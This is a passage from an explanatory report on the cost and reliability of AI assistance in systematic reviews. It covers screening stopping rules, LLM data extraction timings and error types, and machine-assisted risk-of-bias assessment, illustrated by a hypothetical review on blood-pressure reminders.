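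A common rule is to stop screening after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* set the number at 50 and applied the rule once the reviewer had read more than a tenth of the records. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated this rule 100 times on each of 21 sets of records from finished reviews. The rule saved 41% of the screening on average, but recall was below 95% in 39% of the runs. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, add that the 5th percentile of recall was as low as 53% and call such a risk unacceptable in any review.

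The rule of stopping after a long run of irrelevant records fails because such a run shows only that relevant records are rare among those left. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, stopping misses 10 relevant records when 500 are unread and 100 when 5,000 are unread.

Another approach is to estimate the number of relevant studies in advance and stop on reaching it. In an example from *When to stop reviewing*, a reviewer finds five relevant records in a random 100 and concludes that a set of 10,000 contains about 500. With such a small sample, the real number could easily be anywhere from 160 to 1,100. Even a larger sample often fails. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen considered a sample of 1,000 from a set of 20,000 records that contains 500 relevant ones, with a target of 95% recall. In 48% of cases the estimate is too low and the reviewer stops too early. In 29% it is so high that the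 reviewer never reaches the target and reads everything. The method saves work and meets its target only in the remaining 23%.

Measuring recall directly takes even more work. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the documents are relevant, the sample has to contain about 38,500 documents, 13 times as many records as the median review has.

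Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a test that avoids estimating the total. At some point the reviewer stops following the ranking and reads the remaining records in random order. Suppose the reviewer had found A relevant records before this switch, has found S by now, and wants a recall of at least t. The smallest number of relevant records that must have been left at the switch for recall to be below target is

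K = S/t − A + 1, rounded down.

The reviewer then calculates the probability of finding so few relevant records in the random part if there had been K to find, and stops when it falls below 5%. With A and S both 100 and t at 0.95, K is 6, the same value as m earlier. The test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which is exact for draws without replacement, but when the random part contains no relevant records, the probability is close to (1 − f)^m.

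Proving that a search has reached its recall target can take much more reading than reaching it. One of their test sets had 5,999 records, of which 47 were relevant. Using the model's ranking, a reviewer found 45 of them after reading 970 records, which met the target. To prove it, the reviewer had to rule out three or more relevant records among the other 5,029. By the formula above, that takes reading about 3,200 more records even if none of them is relevant, over three times the number read to find the 45. In another set, recall would have been too low only if at least 13 relevant records were left among 3,369, so reading about 700 more would have been enough.

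Across all the test sets, the random-order test saved an average of 15% of the screening and missed its target in 3.3% of runs. A variant skips the random screening and treats the most recently screened of the ranked records as if they were a random sample. This should be cautious, because the ranking puts likelier records first. The variant saved 17% and missed its target in about 1% of runs. A modern model would find the relevant studies sooner than the simple classifier used for the ranking, but it would not reduce the random reading that comes afterwards.

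In a third kind of test, reviewers hide some known relevant records from the model and screen until the ranking turns them up again. In the version Yang and colleagues describe, reviewers read records at random until they have ten relevant ones, hide those ten, and stop once all of them have come up. If 1% of records are relevant, the random reading alone takes about 1,000 records. Finding all ten again supports a claim of only about 74% recall at 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A claim of 95% recall would take 59 hidden records, about twice the number of relevant studies in the median review. A larger hidden set isn't always better. In an example in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a team that hides 22 records may stop with one still missing. Hiding 23 to 29 only adds work, because the team may still leave no more than one unfound.

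In live use, stopping rules save a useful but unpredictable amount of reading. *Artificial Intelligence Software to Accelerate Screening for Living Systematic Reviews* reports on seven reviews that used a program called LitQuest. People had to read 45% of the records on average before the program's rule let them stop, and in one review they had to read all 4,915. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 published reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read. Of these, 57 gave no stopping criterion, so their readers can't tell how much may be missing.

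### Paying less for a weaker guarantee

Teams without the resources for a strong guarantee can openly choose a weaker one. Callaghan and colleagues recommend lowering the recall target or the confidence level and keeping a reliable test, rather than switching to an unreliable rule that saves more work. With 100 relevant studies found, lowering confidence from 95% to 80% reduces the share of rejected records to read from 39% to 24%, while lowering the recall target from 95% to 90% instead reduces it to 22%. Either could be a sensible choice for a rapid review that has to inform a decision next month.

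The AI also keeps fewer records for people to read if it is allowed to miss some relevant ones. People had to read about 10% of the records when Zabaleta and Lin required their models to find every relevant record in the test set, and about 6% when they accepted 95% of the relevant records.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) bases the decision to stop screening on the review's answer instead of on recall. It covers reviews of medical tests, where a reader might want to know if a test detects more than 75% of cases. After each relevant study, the main rule recalculates the test's accuracy from all the studies found so far, and it stops once the 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. On 135 questions of this kind, people would have read only about 26% of the records and found 42% of the relevant studies, and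 the answer would have matched the one from the full evidence 92.6% of the time. For false alarms, with a threshold of 10%, they would have read 15% of the records and found 31% of the relevant studies, and the answer would have matched 97% of the time.

These savings are less impressive next to one of the older rules in the same comparison, which stops screening when relevant studies start to turn up much more slowly. On the question about detected cases, that rule also stopped after about 25% of the records, but by then 91% of the relevant studies had been found, and the answer was right 98% of the time. The newer rule was better at continuing the screening when the evidence couldn't settle the question. But it shifts some of the work to data extraction, because somebody has to extract each study's numbers before screening can go on. It also suits only readers with a single yes-or-no question.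 Ruth and Daniel want to know by how much reminders lower blood pressure, so the missing studies still matter to them.

All of this holds AI to a standard that people rarely meet. Teams that screen by hand don't usually prove that their recall is 95%, and the reviewer and the students in the study by Figalová and colleagues fell well short of that. But when two parties screen independently, comparing their results gives a rough estimate of how many studies both missed, without extra screening. The reviewer and the students both found 212 of the eligible studies, the reviewer alone found another 50, and the students alone another 48. If their misses were independent, the number that both overlooked would be about 50 × 48/212, or 11. The models in the study found six studies that both had missed. The estimate tends to be too low when everyone misses the same obscure abstracts, but it takes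 one line of arithmetic, while checking a sample of the rejected studies can take days.

The same check works with a model in place of the second person, as long as the first person screens every record without seeing the model's answers. The reviewer and the first GPT-5.4 run found 307 of the 316 known eligible studies, compared with 310 for the reviewer and the students. The two pairs passed 648 and 647 papers to the next stage. The formula predicts about ten studies missed by both the reviewer and GPT-5.4, and the known number is nine. The two human passes took 47 hours and the mixed pair took about 20, not counting the time spent on the prompt, for a time ratio of 0.43. The true number of misses may be higher for both pairs, because nobody read the full text of the 209 records that all four main workflows rejected. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of those records, and a second look showed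 that two of the 13 deserved a full reading.

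## Checking extracted data

Once Ruth and Daniel have settled on their ten trials, a model can fill in the extraction table within minutes. Checking that table looks easier than checking 940 rejected abstracts, because all the correct answers are in ten papers they already have. In most published timings, AI assistance saved between about a fifth and more than four-fifths of the human time, but in one review it took longer than working by hand.

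### A comparison inside six working reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison so far, using six reviews that were already under way. People extracted the data from 63 studies in the usual way. Separately, Anthropic's Claude (versions 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now old) extracted the same data and a person verified the result. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which table then compared all 9,341 data items, and checked the original paper wherever the two tables differed.

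The routes agreed on 77.2% of the items. After adjudicators settled the rest, the AI-assisted route was right on 91.0% of items and the human-only route on 89.0%. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, made up 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without. Studies averaged 148 items each, so about 13 items per study were wrong with AI and 16 without, including about four major errors either way. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because items counted as correct when both routes made the same mistake.

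The median time per study fell from 125 minutes with human-only extraction to 84 with Claude, a ratio of 0.67. Gartlehner (2025) describes the AI as "replacing one human" in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of slides about the project. The human-only method therefore probably used two people, one to extract and one to verify. That would fit the 125 minutes, since Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues report an average of 107 minutes for the two tasks together. Based on the proportions in their survey and in the study by Gates and colleagues, extraction alone would have taken roughly 83 to 100 of the 125 minutes. Verifying Claude's table thus took almost as long as filling it in by hand would have, and most of the saving came from using one person instead of two.

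Gartlehner's slides also give the median times for each review:

| Review topic | Studies | Items per study | Human-only | AI-assisted | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing tobacco use in young people | 7 | 42 | 113 min | 45 min | 0.40 |
| Counselling to prevent heart disease | 7 | 466 | 184 min | 106 min | 0.58 |
| Introducing programmes to prevent mental illness in young people | 11 | 81 | 173 min | 101 min | 0.58 |
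| Care of bereaved people | 20 | 67 | 111 min | 83 min | 0.75 |
| Preventing hospital-acquired infections | 10 | 180 | 111 min | 85 min | 0.77 |
| Nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery | 8 | 220 | 60 min | 85 min | 1.42 |

The slides give no reason why AI made the nerve-block review slower. The AI-assisted work took 85 minutes, the same as in the review of hospital infections, but the human-only work was unusually fast. It took 60 minutes for about 220 items, or 16 seconds per item, the fastest of the six reviews. In the tobacco review, people took more than two and a half minutes per item by hand. Perhaps the nerve-block papers had long tables of pain scores, which people could copy about as fast as they could compare them with the AI's output. But people also worked quickly by hand in the review of heart disease counselling, at 24 seconds per item, and AI still saved 42% of the time.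 The nerve-block comparison used parallel groups and only eight studies, so one unusually fast extractor in the human-only group could also explain the result.

Gartlehner and colleagues warn that tracking time consistently was hard, so small differences between the reviews mean little. In an earlier preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, they concluded that a language model can improve accuracy and save time. In the journal version, they say only that AI-assisted extraction may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which is safer wording because extraction became slower in one review in six.

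### Timings from other studies

Sercombe and colleagues measured 36 minutes of extraction and 13 minutes of checking on 20 studies, which gives a much lower ratio of 0.36. Their comparator was one person extracting the data without a second person verifying it.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, tested two models, Moonshot-v1-128k and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 107 trials of complementary medicine. Extraction took 14.7 minutes when a person and a model worked together, compared with 86.9 minutes for what the abstract calls "conventional methods". The ratio, 0.17, is lower still. The 86.9 minutes may be one person's time, since it is close to half the 172 minutes that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues report for two independent extractions. If it covers two people, the ratio against one person's time would be about 0.34, close to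 Sercombe's.

The saving was much smaller in a randomised trial by Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*. Five experienced reviewers in Japan each worked through four papers about mpox, some with a summary by OpenAI's o3 model and others with only the paper itself. Their times, recorded automatically by a web form, averaged 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After allowing for differences between people and papers, the estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3. The reviewers' work was fully accurate with and without the summary.

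The design made a large saving unlikely. Reviewers had to download the paper, summarise it, assess it, propose a clinical action and submit the form. The model helped only with the summary, and it received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of a typical one.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* found that people extracted data faster and more accurately with an AI model's help. Their accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.80 without it.

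A related task is extracting information from trial protocols, which set out how a trial will run and can exceed 100 pages. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, gave 13 clinical research coordinators two protocols each. The coordinators filled in an empty spreadsheet for one protocol, and for the other they reviewed and corrected a spreadsheet already filled in by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Reviewing and correcting took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 150 for filling in the empty spreadsheet, and the means were 121 and 168. The coordinators reported their own times, and all three authors work for the company behind the system.

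The reviewed spreadsheets were also better than the ones people filled in from scratch. For adverse events, they scored an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 46 for those made without AI, partly because people working without AI often left a field empty when the answer was hard to find. But the coordinators seem to have accepted most of what the model gave them. Before any human review, the same AI set-up scored 78 for adverse events, 69 for treatments and 71 for the schedule of visits across the available protocols. After the coordinators' review, the scores were 76, 67 and 69. The coordinators saw a random selection of protocols, so differences of a few points mean nothing. Only the eligibility criteria improved much, from 78 to 94. The scoring may also have favoured AI-written answers, because a language model did it, using a reference that other models had helped to build.

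| Study | Sample | Model | Human comparator | AI-assisted time | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 107 trials | Moonshot-v1-128k, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Conventional methods", 86.9 min | 14.7 min | 0.17 |
| Sercombe and colleagues | 20 studies | Custom version of ChatGPT | One person, 36 min | 13 min | 0.36 |
| Babaeipour and colleagues | 13 coordinators, two protocols each | GPT-4o mini | One person, 150 min | 90 min | 0.60 |
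| Gartlehner and colleagues | 63 studies in six reviews | Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet | Human-only team, probably two people, 125 min | 84 min | 0.67 |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 20 extraction tasks | o3 | One person, 34.5 min | 27.5 min | 0.80 |

Sercombe's ratio is lower than Gartlehner's mainly because Sercombe's checkers were much faster. People extracted data at similar speeds in both studies and in Gates and colleagues' study. Judging by the percentages that Sercombe and colleagues report, their tables had about 39 fields per study, so people took about 56 seconds to extract a field and 20 seconds to check one. In Gartlehner's six reviews, the human-only route took about 51 seconds per item and the AI-assisted route 34. Gates and colleagues' reviewers took 47 seconds per fact by hand and 39 with ExaCT. The choice of comparator does not explain the gap between Sercombe's ratio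 and Gartlehner's, because against one person working alone, Gartlehner's would rise to between 0.84 and 1, even further from Sercombe's 0.36.

A check may be fast because the data were simple, the output was easy to read or the checker was not very thorough. Sercombe and colleagues do not report how many errors remained after the 13 minutes, so any of these could explain the speed. Lai and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 97% for the assisted route, which suggests that a quick check can work well on some sets of trials. In Gartlehner's reviews, 9.0% of the items were still wrong after 84 minutes.

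The timings also cover different parts of the work. Sercombe and colleagues went through five versions of their instructions and tested each change on other papers before they began timing. Ishikane and colleagues' figures include reading and judgement that the model did not attempt to replace, which moves the ratio closer to 1. For a team planning a review, Gartlehner's 0.67 is the most useful starting point because it comes from real reviews and has an accompanying error rate. The ratio for any single review may be quite different, since the ratios range from 0.40 to 1.42.

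### How long one value takes to check

Much of this variation probably comes from the mix of values in the table. Numbers that the paper states outright are the quickest to check. Suppose the model enters 412 participants for one of Ruth and Daniel's trials, along with the sentence "We randomised 412 adults" and its page number. Daniel can open the page and confirm in a few seconds that the sentence is there and means what the table says.

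Several tools now provide such links. In *EVISTREAMS*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source web platform they built for dental guidelines. A specialist first defines each field, with hints about where to look and rules such as using the number of people analysed rather than the number enrolled. A language model then fills in the form and attaches the exact words it relied on for each value. The reviewer can click a value to see that passage in the original PDF. A reviewer who changes a value attaches a new quotation, so the platform keeps the model's answer, the correction and the source of each.

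In EviStreams, two reviewers check every value without seeing each other's entries, and a third person settles any disagreements. Both reviewers see the model's answers from the start, so their checks are not fully independent. Checking everything twice also uses up much of the time that the links save. If each check took half as long as extraction, as Gates and colleagues found for a human colleague's table, the two checks would take about as much working time as one person extracting the data, or half as much as two people, not counting the third person's time.

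*From Chaos to Clarity* (2026) also links values to the source text and describes the result as an order-of-magnitude reduction in primary extraction time. That comparison sets the system's processing time against the roughly 36 minutes a person took in Sercombe's study, but leaves out the 13 minutes people in that study spent on checking. Including them would reduce the saving to a little less than two-thirds.

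A quotation is less useful when the model had to calculate the value. In an example from Gartlehner's slides, Claude reported that a drug trial had 17 women in its placebo group. The paper gave figures only for men, so Claude had subtracted the number of men from the total. Searching the paper for "17" would not have confirmed the answer, so the checker has to find both numbers (about 42 people and 25 men, going by the percentages) and repeat the subtraction.

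Statistical conversions take longer. Suppose one of Ruth and Daniel's trials reports that blood pressure fell by 4 points among 100 people who received reminders, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 6. The review needs the standard deviation, which is

√100 × (6 − 2) ÷ 3.92, or about 10.2.

The 3.92 is the width of a 95% interval measured in standard errors. To check the result, Daniel has to confirm that the interval is a 95% one, that it describes this group and not the difference between the two groups, and that 100 is the number of people analysed. Then he repeats the calculation. If the model had left out the √100, it would have entered 1.02, which looks just as plausible in a table. The same mistake in both groups would make the trial look ten times as precise as it is, and the meta-analysis would give it 100 times its proper weight.

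For ratios, Gartlehner recommends in his slides telling the model to convert the ratio and its confidence interval to logarithms before calculating the standard error. For a risk ratio of 0.80 with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, this gives a standard error of 0.114. Skipping the logarithms gives 0.092, which would give the trial about one and a half times its proper weight. Checking the result takes almost the same steps as calculating it. Displaying the input numbers beside their quotations would save some searching, but the checker would still have to decide whether they were the right inputs.

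The values that take longest to check are also the ones that models have tended to get wrong. The output of Sercombe's model matched the human extractor's on more than 90% of facts about the studies and their participants, but on only 77.5% of statistical results. The model tended to extract data from the running text and miss results that some papers gave only in tables. Machine extraction will therefore save less time on a review that consists mainly of outcome data than on one that mainly describes its studies.

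### When the quotation is real but the value is wrong

A program can quickly confirm that a quotation appears in a paper, but someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the extracted value (*ReviewPilot*, 2026). ReviewPilot, a system for screening and extraction, was scored on the share of fields where the extracted values matched a reference set and at least one attached excerpt appeared in the paper. It scored 70% to 71%, compared with 53% to 56% for a single prompt to the same models.

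Suppose Daniel sees a drop of 4 points in the extracted data, linked to the sentence "Systolic pressure fell by 4 points in the reminder group". The paper does contain that sentence, and the number is correct, but it is the result after three months and the review needs the result after six. The time point is in a heading two paragraphs earlier, and the six-month result is in a table on another page. If Daniel reads only the linked sentence, he will approve the wrong value. To catch the mistake, he has to read the surrounding text and know what else the paper reports.

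Mistakes of this kind are common. Kosuri and colleagues tested EviStreams with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, and compared the results with data from published reviews. A specialist checked 1,003 differences from 52 studies, chosen mostly because they had many low-scoring fields, and found that 298 were model errors. In 160 of those, the model had mostly found real information but attached it to the wrong treatment group, time point, set of patients or total. Sercombe's older model made the same kind of mistake, such as reporting the number of people at the start of a study as the number at follow-up.

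When a number has been taken from the wrong place in a paper, a link to its source can make the error harder to notice, because it takes the reader straight to a passage that seems to confirm it. A few seconds are enough to check a linked value only when the paper has one possible answer. In a trial with three groups and four follow-up visits, a checker has to make sure that the number comes from the right group and visit, out of twelve combinations.

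Comparing a value with the text can also lead a checker to reject a correct entry. In about 24% of the 1,003 differences, the model had given the literal value, while the published reviewers had followed a convention they did not write down, such as calculating a standard deviation, converting a dose or reading a number off a graph. A checker needs the review's rules as well as the paper to know which value is right, and working out an unwritten rule may take longer than finding the number.

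### Confirming that a paper does not report something

An entry of "not reported" can't be linked to a sentence in the paper. If the model enters it for the number of people who dropped out of a trial, Daniel has to read the whole paper to confirm it, because the number could be in the methods, the results, a flow diagram, a footnote to a table or an online supplement. A word search could miss the number, since authors may write "withdrew", "discontinued" or "lost to follow-up", or give only the numbers of people who started and finished.

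To confirm a "not reported" entry, a checker has to search the trial report just as someone extracting the data by hand would. Checking these entries therefore takes about as long as extracting them, however good the model is. Suppose one person takes 16 minutes to extract a trial's data and spends 6 of those minutes looking for facts that aren't reported. A thorough checker also needs those 6 minutes, so the ratio of checking time to extraction time for the whole trial can't fall below 6/16, or about 0.38, even if every other value takes no time to confirm.

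Checking even one missing entry takes a careful reading of the whole paper, but the same reading can settle the others, so a table with ten missing entries takes only a little longer to check than a table with one. The papers in Ishikane's trial averaged 3,365 words, which would take 14 minutes to read at an assumed 240 words a minute, not counting tables or supplements. People in Sercombe's and Lai's studies took about that long to do the entire extraction check. If the papers in those studies were of similar length, the checkers probably skimmed them, searched for keywords or accepted some of the missing entries without checking.

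Trusting a model's "not specified" entries without checking them is risky, because missed data are the most common error in several studies. Sercombe's model most often erred by writing "not specified" for something that the paper did contain. Gartlehner's slides describe an earlier test on ten trials, in which Claude made six errors in 160 items, four of which were missed data. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, another study of Claude, it got 98 of 1,873 items wrong. In about 38% of these errors, Claude overlooked information that the paper stated, and in the rest it failed to work out something that the paper implied. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested three other models, all now old, on 58 trials. Most of what the models extracted was right, but they left out a lot. Instructions written for each medical topic raised recall by up to 15%.

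Human verification did not remove the problem in Gartlehner's six reviews. These are the errors that remained at the end of each route, as a share of all data items:

| Type of error | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The AI-assisted table still lacked about eight items per study after a person had verified it. These omissions outnumbered the other three types of error combined. People working without AI missed slightly more, so human extraction has this weakness too. Kosuri and colleagues found the same weakness in published reviews in which two people had extracted every study independently. In about 27% of the differences they examined, the published entry was wrong, blank or falsely marked as not reported.

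The model may also leave out an entire row, such as the results for a subgroup or a later visit. The checker then doesn't have even a "not reported" entry as a warning. Of the 298 genuine errors that Kosuri and colleagues found, 75 were missing rows and another 63 were false "not reported" entries. The problem is larger in crop science, because one paper may describe several experiments in different places and years, each with several treatments. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tested models on papers about intercropping, the practice of growing two or more crops together. Many records were missing, and many values were wrong or attached to the wrong record.

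A checker can look for missing rows without reading every cell by listing the groups, time points and outcomes in the paper and comparing that list with the rows in the table. EviStreams extracts tables in a similar order. The model first identifies each row, for example by its drug and dose, and then fills in the rest of that row separately. Kosuri and colleagues designed this to stop the model from losing rows, but it could also let the checker correct a short list of rows before looking at hundreds of values. Someone still has to make a list from the paper to compare with the model's rows.

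### Timings with current models

All the extraction times above come from models that their developers have since replaced. Measurements of how long people take to check a table made by a 2026 model are hard to find. Kosuri and colleagues report accuracy and errors for three such models, but no checking times. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a study that would nearly repeat Gartlehner's comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 trials of treatments for children. One team will have a person extract the data and another person verify them, while the other will have a person verify Claude's output. The planned outcomes include agreement, accuracy and the severity of errors, but not time. In *Evaluation of machine learning assisted data extraction for supporting systematic reviews*, a team at RTI Health Solutions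 did measure time, in a review of treatments for movement disorders.

Newer models should leave fewer values to correct, but the number also depends on how well the team describes what it wants. In tests by Kosuri and colleagues, the choice between the three models usually changed the results by only a few points. But on one form about tests for oral cancer, removing the hints, rules and examples cut Claude's score from 0.72 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The other two models' scores fell by about as much. Writing and testing those instructions adds to the set-up time. Kosuri and colleagues suggest trying them out on three to five papers, which would be up to half of Ruth and Daniel's ten trials.

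A better model could save most of the remaining time if people could safely accept its "not reported" entries without reading the paper. They would need evidence that these entries in particular are reliable, since a model could be accurate overall and still get many of them wrong. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's table has 50 such entries, and they check every one and find no mistakes. By Lijo's rule of thumb, that would only support an upper limit of about 6% on the share of the model's "not reported" entries that are false in similar papers, and they would have had to read all ten trials to get it.

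## Checking judgements about study quality

Ruth and Daniel now need to decide how much to trust each of their ten trials. A model can fill in a risk-of-bias form as quickly as an extraction table, with a rating and a supporting quotation for every item. Daniel can easily confirm that a quotation is in the paper, but the right rating often depends on something the paper leaves out.

### What one judgement involves

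RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, has 22 questions in five domains: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. Reviewers answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and a flowchart turns the answers into a rating for each domain. Under the older RoB 1, which many teams still use, reviewers rate each domain directly as low, high or unclear risk.

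One of the questions is about allocation concealment, which means the people enrolling patients can't know which group the next patient will join. Without it, a nurse who knows the next patient will get reminders might pick someone who seems likely to take their tablets anyway. The reminders would then look more effective than they are.

Suppose a trial report says only "We randomised participants using a computer-generated list". Asked whether the list was concealed, the model quotes this sentence and answers "probably yes". The sentence shows that the list was random, but it could still have been pinned to the clinic wall. Daniel reads the rest of the paper and finds nothing more. He could answer "no information". Or he could accept "probably yes", reasoning that an experienced trials unit ran the study and probably concealed the list but left out the detail to save words. If the groups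 were similar at the start, "no information" leads to a rating of some concerns and "probably yes" leads to low risk.

Real reviewers disagree about this. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), three experienced reviewers assessed 40 trials that Cochrane authors had already rated. Their ratings for randomisation matched the Cochrane ratings in 80% of the trials. Some of the disagreements probably arose because some Cochrane authors had inferred concealment from the trial team's reputation. Ratings for measurement of the outcome matched in only 67.5% of the trials. The main dispute was over results that patients report themselves, when the patients know which treatment they got but the person recording their answers does not. Ruth and Daniel will face the same question if a trial asked people how many tablets they took.

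Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, had two experts assess the same 20 trials with RoB 2. Their agreement was 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One was simply more cautious than the other, and they agreed on everything after a meeting. So if Daniel disagrees with a model's rating, he may have found a mistake or only a different convention. The error rate e in the cost formula depends on whose convention counts as correct.

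### RobotReviewer online and in live reviews

The first timings of this kind of check predate today's language models and come from RobotReviewer, an open-source program trained on thousands of trial reports from Cochrane reviews. It suggests either "low" or "high/unclear" risk for four of the RoB 1 domains and highlights the sentences that support each suggestion.

*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) tested RobotReviewer online with 41 volunteers. Each volunteer assessed four papers, two with RobotReviewer's suggestions filled in and two without. They took an average of 755 seconds per paper with suggestions and 824 without. They left 91% of the suggested ratings and 62% of the highlights unchanged.

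The ratio of the average times is 0.92, but the paper's headline figure is a 25% time saving. This comes from a statistical model that estimates a relative time of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92). The model compares each volunteer with themselves and uses proportional differences, so a few very slow assessments count for less. Its estimate applies to a typical paper, and the change in a team's total hours would be closer to the 0.92 ratio.

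Three years later, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reported a randomised trial in ongoing reviews. For each study, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form filled in by RobotReviewer, and the other received a blank one. Seven of the 15 teams finished, with 145 studies between them. Reviewers were about equally accurate with the tool (88.8%) and without it (90.2%). The tool saved an average of 1.40 minutes per assessment, but the confidence interval ran from 5.20 minutes saved to 2.41 minutes lost.

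The average saving was slightly larger in the live trial (84 seconds) than online (69 seconds), although the live trial is easy to read as a failure to repeat the online result. The online result looks clearer mainly because it was more precise. Each online volunteer worked both with and without the tool, under the same conditions, whereas reviewers in the live trial used the tool in very different ways and more than half the teams dropped out. The live trial's interval easily includes both no saving and a saving of 3.4 minutes, which would be 25% of the online volunteers' unaided time.

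The saving may also be smaller in live reviews. Reviewers usually assess bias while they extract data, so they have to read the paper anyway. The online task left out missing data and selective reporting, and judging these usually takes more analysis than finding a sentence. The volunteers were also probably keener on new tools than most reviewers. Neither study tested these explanations.

Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, hoped to time RobotReviewer in two reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, but couldn't compare it with manual work because neither project leader wanted a fully manual group. Their interviews suggest why the time savings varied so much. Newer reviewers used the highlighted text to see where to look, while experienced ones found the irrelevant parts distracting. One reviewer said the highlighted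 sentences weren't always sufficient, so the team had to check the article too, although this was quick for well-conducted trials.

### Timings with language models

Lai and colleagues, whose extraction timings gave a time ratio of 0.17, also timed risk-of-bias assessment. It took 5.9 minutes per trial with a model's help and 10.4 with conventional methods, a ratio of 0.57. The proportional saving was therefore much smaller for these judgements than for data extraction.

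As with the earlier steps, the larger reported savings usually leave out the time a person spends checking the output. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compares 1.9 minutes of machine time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 31.5 minutes for a person. The model's overall ratings matched the reviewers' in only 65% to 70% of trials, so a team would have had many ratings to correct. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* (2025) reports a roughly 49-fold speedup by comparing 19.2 seconds of machine time with 16.2 minutes of human time.

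Two studies from 2026 did time the check. In the conference abstract *Evaluation of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk of Bias Assessments for Supporting Systematic Reviews*, Lunan, Thurairajah and colleagues describe using an AI tool to answer the RoB 2 questions for 24 trials in movement disorders. Checking and correcting its answers took an average of 8 minutes per trial, compared with 30 for a manual assessment. Including the time spent writing and testing the prompts, the average was 23 minutes, so the set-up took about six hours. Spread over Ruth and Daniel's ten trials, the set-up would add 36 minutes to each, for a total of 44 minutes and a ratio of almost 1.5. At these speeds, a review needs at least 17 trials before the tool saves any time, unless the team can reuse prompts from an earlier review.

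Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, separately timed finding the evidence and checking the rating. They trained a small open model, Gemma 2, on past RoB 1 assessments. Two clinicians used it to make 161 judgements about 24 trials. For each judgement, a clinician found the relevant passage in the paper. The model then proposed a rating, picked a quotation from the passage and wrote a short explanation, and the clinician checked all three. The first clinician spent 330 minutes finding passages and 52.3 minutes checking the output. Two experienced reviewers working without the model took 947 and 1,088 minutes.

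| Study | Tool | People alone, per trial | People with AI, per trial | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soboczenski and colleagues | RobotReviewer | 13.7 min | 12.6 min | 0.92 |
| Lai and colleagues | Moonshot-v1-128k, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4 min | 5.9 min | 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 39.5 and 45.3 min | 15.9 min | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Lunan and colleagues | AI tool for RoB 2 | 30 min | 8 min (23 with set-up) | 0.27 (0.77 with set-up) |

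The two lowest ratios have the weakest comparators. Lunan and colleagues took the 30 minutes from their researchers' usual averages instead of timing manual work on the same trials. In the study by Li and colleagues, different people did the assisted and unassisted work, and the unassisted reviewers could also consult protocols and trial registers. The clinician's 15.9 minutes would give a ratio of 0.76 if divided by the 21 minutes per trial that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues report.

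### Does checking a judgement mean making it again?

To check the model's answer on concealment properly, Daniel has to find what the paper reports about enrolment, notice what it leaves out, and decide whether the gap matters in this trial before he can compare his answer with the model's. He would have done all the work before that comparison without the model, and even a better model could not find a description of concealment that isn't in the paper. If this is right, c is about as large as g for judgements, and the cost ratio stays near 1 however good the model becomes.

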